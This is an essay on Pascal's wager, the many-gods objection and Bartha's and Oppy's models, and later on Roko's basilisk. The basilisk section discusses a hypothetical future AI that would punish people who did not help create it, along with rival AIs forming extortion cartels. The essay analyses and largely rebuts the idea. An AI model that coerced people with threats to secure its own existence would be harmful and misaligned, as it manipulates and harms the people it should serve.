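Gangs and armies exist, and their targets have some idea of what they want. Philosophers have also asked what to do about threateners who may not exist. The best-known case is Pascal's wager, named after the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal. Suppose that God, if he exists, gives infinite happiness to people who believe in him and to nobody else. If p is the probability that he exists, and everything in this life has a finite value, believing is worth

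p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (a finite amount) = ∞.

Not believing is worth only a finite amount, so anyone who wants the highest expected value should try to believe for any nonzero p, however small.

Pascal's God offers a reward, but someone who loses infinite happiness by refusing is in the same position as a client whose patron stops paying. To comply, a person gives up whatever living as a believer requires, and the punishment for refusing is infinite.

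### Rival gods

Denis Diderot, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, replied to Pascal that an imam could reason the same way. Duncan (2018), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, illustrates this with a god who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Their demands conflict, and obeying either has infinite expected value. The villager between two armies could weigh each punishment by its probability, but that doesn't help choose between the gods, because 60% of infinity and 1% of infinity are both infinite. So Pascal's argument for obeying one god also supports obeying the other.

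The wager still counts against atheism, because disbelief has only finite value. Adding a god who saves everybody would make that value infinite too, but a believer could answer that she is saved if either that god or her own exists. Critics since Leslie Stephen in 1898 have therefore added a god who saves only sceptics. Christians, Muslims and sceptics are then each saved by exactly one god, and the wager favours none of them.

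Duncan thinks this objection proves too much. He imagines two lottery tickets with the same infinite prize. One has a 999,999 in a million chance of winning, and the other has a one in a million chance. Both have infinite expected value, but it would be absurd to be indifferent between them. Some defenders of the wager therefore propose choosing whichever option is most likely to win the infinite prize. If that is right, a Christian can reply that her god is more likely to exist than the god who saves sceptics, and listing other possible gods doesn't refute her.

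### When belief follows the better wager

Bartha (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, asks what happens to someone who still has doubts but follows Pascal's advice to act in ways that strengthen belief. As she does, her probabilities should keep changing until they settle. Bartha models this with mathematics like that used for competing populations, in which a type that does better than average grows.

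*Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (Oppy 2018) explains Bartha's method, which begins by replacing infinite values with relative ones, counting salvation as 1 and everything else as 0. This also answers the objection that, with infinite values, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is as good as believing, because half of infinity is still infinity. With relative values, if p is the probability that believing brings salvation, believing is worth p and tossing the coin only p/2.

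Let pᵢ be the probability of god i, Uᵢ the expected relative value of wagering on that god, and Ū the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities. The new probability of god i is then

pᵢ × Uᵢ/Ū.

Suppose a person thinks a jealous god, who rewards only his own followers, is as likely as a generous god, who rewards everybody. Wagering on the jealous god is worth 1, because she is rewarded whichever god exists. Wagering on the generous god is worth 0.5, because she gets nothing if the jealous god exists. She then multiplies each god's probability by the value of wagering on him and divides by the average value, 0.75. The jealous god's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1/0.75, or 0.67. In the next round, wagering on the generous god is worth only 0.33, and the jealous god's probability rises to 0.86.

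If both gods are jealous, each wager is worth exactly the probability of its god. The table shows the first god's probability in three cases.

| Round | Jealous god against a generous one | Two jealous gods, starting at 0.6 and 0.4 | Two jealous gods, starting at 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

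With two jealous gods, each round squares the odds between them. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1 and then about 5 to 1. An exact tie would last forever, but any difference grows with each round. If the more likely god starts with a probability of 0.51, it reaches 0.99 after seven rounds.

Bartha accepts only stable probabilities, those that return to where they were after a small disturbance, and this rules out the tie. He also requires them to recover when the person gives a small probability to a god she hadn't considered. These conditions favor a single jealous god. Oppy gives an example with thirteen possibilities, including gods who reward nobody, gods who reward only some people, and no god at all. The only stable result in this example is to believe entirely in the jealous god.

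The generous god loses because nobody has to obey him to get his reward. Someone with a threatening neighbour and a kind one does have more reason to appease the first, but that is less of a reason to think the kind one doesn't exist. In the first column, a person moves from 50% to 98% without any new evidence about either god, and Oppy doubts that the value of a reward can justify believing in whoever offers it. Bartha's process may describe how a person who follows Pascal's advice loses her doubts, but it doesn't show that those doubts were mistaken.

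The rule also gives little help in choosing between jealous gods. Someone who initially gives one god a probability of 0.51 becomes almost certain of him, while someone who starts at 0.49 becomes almost certain of the other. Their final beliefs are only as trustworthy as the small difference between their first guesses.

### A cartel of gods

Oppy's main objection is that a group of gods can do as well as a single jealous one. In his "jealous cartel", each god rewards anyone who wagers on any member, and nobody else. Suppose a lone jealous god has a probability of 0.4 and a cartel has three members with 0.2 each. The lone god is twice as likely as any one member, but wagering on a member succeeds if any of the three exists, which has a probability of 0.6. Under Bartha's rule, this combined probability rises to 0.69 and then 0.84, as it does for the likelier jealous god in the table.

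Oppy's example has five gods: a lone jealous god, two gods who form a cartel, a generous god, and a perverse god who rewards everyone except his own followers. If each starts at 20%, the cartel's combined probability rises from 40% to 57%, 77% and then 94% over three rounds. The cartel wins whenever its combined starting probability is higher than the lone god's. If we treat every possible division of the starting probabilities as equally likely, a cartel of two beats the lone god three times in four, and a cartel of ten loses to him only once in 1,024 times.

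Bartha's stability requirement excludes the cartel on a technicality. After a small disturbance, belief returns to the cartel, but it may be divided among the members slightly differently from before. It is hard to see why this should matter to the person wagering, since all the members reward the same people. This cartel also avoids the problem of gangs that gain by expelling one another, because Oppy defines its members as gods who reward one another's followers.

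Oppy doesn't recommend worshipping a cartel. Larger cartels do better, so the best one would seem to be infinitely large, which brings back the infinities that Bartha wanted to avoid. Bartha's rule also can't handle some possible gods, such as one who rewards people for refusing to let the hope of a reward influence their beliefs. The rule matches each god with a wager on that god, so it has no place for a god who rewards people for not wagering. Oppy admits that considering such a god while deciding how to wager may be paradoxical. But a god who values intellectual honesty is easier to understand than one who rewards everyone except his own followers.

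Bartha could say that some gods are too far-fetched to deserve any probability. He cites Richard Gale's example of a god who saves only believers who step on exactly one crack in the pavement during their lives, another who requires two cracks, and so on without end. Gale compared these gods to tickets in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, each with an infinitesimal chance of winning. Oppy answers that the gods needn't be equally likely. We could give the one-crack god a probability of 1/2, the two-crack god 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, and none is zero. A long list of possible threateners therefore doesn't make each one negligible, and we still need a reason for giving one more weight than another.

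### When nobody can say which god is likelier

Duncan revives the many-gods objection in a more modest form. He replaces the infinite value of salvation with H, a finite number as large as anyone likes. Let p_C be the probability of a god who saves only Christians and p_S the probability of one who saves only sceptics. Christianity is then a better bet than disbelief only if

p_C − p_S > f/H,

where f is roughly what a person gives up in this life by believing. If f is 10 and H is a trillion, a difference of more than one in 100 billion is enough. Almost everything depends on which god is likelier, even if the difference is tiny.

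Duncan argues that nobody can tell. He considers Christian scripture very weak evidence for the first god, but he thinks a morally perfect god would not exclude people from salvation for innocent beliefs. Philip Quinn had defended a god who does exclude them by arguing that nobody deserves infinite happiness, so nobody can complain about not getting it. Duncan compares this to a teacher who gives sweets to everyone in the class except a child with red hair. None of the children had earned any sweets, but the teacher has still acted wrongly.

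This makes both gods very unlikely, and Duncan would put each at a small fraction of 1% at most. He thinks the god who saves sceptics is slightly less unjust, because the wager is meant for people who lack enough evidence to believe, and this god rewards them for not believing without it. So scripture favours one god and morality favours the other, but nobody can measure such small advantages precisely enough to say which is larger, so the wager can't be used to decide what to believe.

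A reader who finds the scriptures convincing will reject Duncan's estimates, but that reader doesn't need the wager. It is harder to answer someone who admits she can't tell which god is likelier but wants to follow her best guess. With H so large, that guess would outweigh every other consideration in her life, and the next book she read might reverse it. Ignoring the wager seems more reasonable than reorganising her life around a difference she can't detect, although the usual rule of maximising expected value doesn't explain why.

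### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user called Roko posted a similar problem on LessWrong, an internet forum that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko suggested that a powerful and otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would encourage donations and so help bring the AI into existence sooner. People called the idea a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put a person at risk.

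Many later accounts describe what happened inaccurately. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, and that other users promptly rejected his argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. This drew attention to the argument and led outsiders to think the forum's users believed it.

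LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk* explains why most of the forum's users rejected Roko's argument that a future AI might punish people who hadn't helped build it. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change when it was built, so it would only waste resources. Roko relied on decision theories in which two agents who understand each other's reasoning can cooperate without communicating. But such cooperation requires each to know a great deal about the other. A person today has no agreement with a future AI and can't check whether it would carry out a threat she has imagined. The AI would do best if she believed the threat and it never had to punish anyone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he understood, nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

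She can also refuse, which removes the reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong in a discussion of commitment races, says that sensible agents should oppose anyone who bargains by threatening to do what others most want to avoid.

As with any other threat, obeying helps only if it makes punishment less likely. If the AI would punish nobody, or would harm people whatever they did, a person gains nothing by obeying.

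### Other possible AIs

Even someone who doubts these answers has to decide which possible AI to obey. *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020), a blog post, calls the description of the basilisk arbitrary and invents others, such as one that tortures the families of people who didn't create it. These basilisks would compete for people's help, but each would still punish anyone who didn't help it. The objection is stronger if one AI would punish anyone who had helped another.

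Let a be the chance that A will exist and punish people who didn't help it, and b the chance that B will exist and punish those who did. If both would inflict a loss of K, and helping A costs c, then helping makes sense only if

(a − b)K > c.

This has the same form as Duncan's condition. Suppose a and b could each be anything from zero to one in a million. Their difference could then be positive or negative, and the larger K is, the more the answer depends on the sign of that difference. The villager between two armies knew what each army wanted and could find out where its soldiers slept, whereas here the target has heard from neither threatener.

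The difficulty is even greater for threateners in other possible worlds. One commenter in *Is acausal extortion possible*, a LessWrong discussion of threats made without any contact between the parties, points out that we don't know whether such worlds exist, let alone what is happening in them.

In another online discussion, a participant argued that rival AIs would make people better and better offers. One AI might promise a reward for helping as well as a punishment for refusing. Another might offer the same reward for less help, and so on until the best offer was a large reward for doing almost nothing. Someone else replied that AIs that didn't have to keep their promises could promise anything. Gangs that sell protection do undercut one another if a shopkeeper can choose between them, but the shopkeeper sees real offers and can find out whether a gang keeps its word. With AIs that are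 only possible, the target has to imagine the competing offers itself.

For the same reason, the size of an imagined punishment means very little. In the model of Dutta and colleagues, a group won't threaten more than it has the means to carry out. An imagined threatener has no such limit, because anyone can imagine a worse punishment. Alan Hájek saw a similar danger in putting a finite number on salvation, since each religious sect could claim that its god offered more. Duncan replies that the number only means that salvation is better than anything else. If so, a larger number is no reason for a believer to prefer one god to another.

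### Would the contrary demands cancel out?

People who still took the basilisk seriously raised several objections to this reply in forum discussions in 2025 and 2026. One was that the possibilities aren't equally likely. Many people expect someone to build a very powerful AI, and an AI with almost any goal would prefer to exist so it could pursue that goal. An AI that punishes people for not helping it therefore seems more likely than one that punishes them for helping.

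This objection is partly right. Some participants had dismissed any particular AI because there are so many possible ones, perhaps 10^100 or more. As with Gale's gods, a long list doesn't make all its members equally likely, so we can't assume that a and b are equal. But an AI that wants to exist also has reason to want its rivals not built first. If helping A makes B less likely to exist, and B wants to exist too, then B has as much reason to object to that help as A has to want it. Wanting to exist also differs from wanting to punish people, because an AI that could punish anyone would already exist.

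Another participant suggested that Roko's version might be a focal point, an option that people settle on because it stands out. Schelling popularized the idea with examples such as two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. More people have heard of the basilisk than of its imagined rivals, so more people might obey it, and a future AI might have more to gain by behaving as the basilisk does.

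A focal point helps people coordinate when they want to and expect one another to notice the same option. The target of a threat doesn't want to coordinate. The basilisk's fame among people who discuss thought experiments also tells us little about what engineers will build or what goals the resulting AI will have. People mostly know the basilisk as an idea that others rejected. A user called Gwern, quoted on LessWrong, reported that only a few of the forum's members took it very seriously. If a future AI looked back at how people had responded, it would find that nearly all of them had ignored the threat.

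The most interesting objection is that AIs with different goals might make the same demand. They might all punish people who hadn't helped build any of them, much as the gods in Oppy's cartel reward one another's followers. Rival threateners can put much more pressure on a target when they want the same thing, and a person would no longer need to guess which AI to obey.

But Oppy can define his gods as members of a cartel, whereas the AIs would need a reason to join one. If the candidates have very different goals, each loses a lot when people build another instead. If they are so alike that each would be content to see another built, that conflict disappears, but a person who could only affect which of them came first would have little to offer them. They could still all want one of their kind built soon rather than never. But they would have to settle on this demand before any of them existed,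 and each would have to keep to it afterwards, when it could save resources by punishing nobody.

AIs might equally agree to oppose such threats. Some participants expected powerful agents to share a norm against extortion, because extortion leaves them worse off as a group. Others replied that such a norm might protect only the agents, not humans. A coalition against extortion is as easy to imagine as a coalition of extortionists, and neither side had evidence about what such agents would agree to.

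Even if the AIs all made the same demand, that would remove only the problem of choosing between them. They would still gain nothing by punishing people for a past that can't be changed, and nobody alive today could check whether they would do it.
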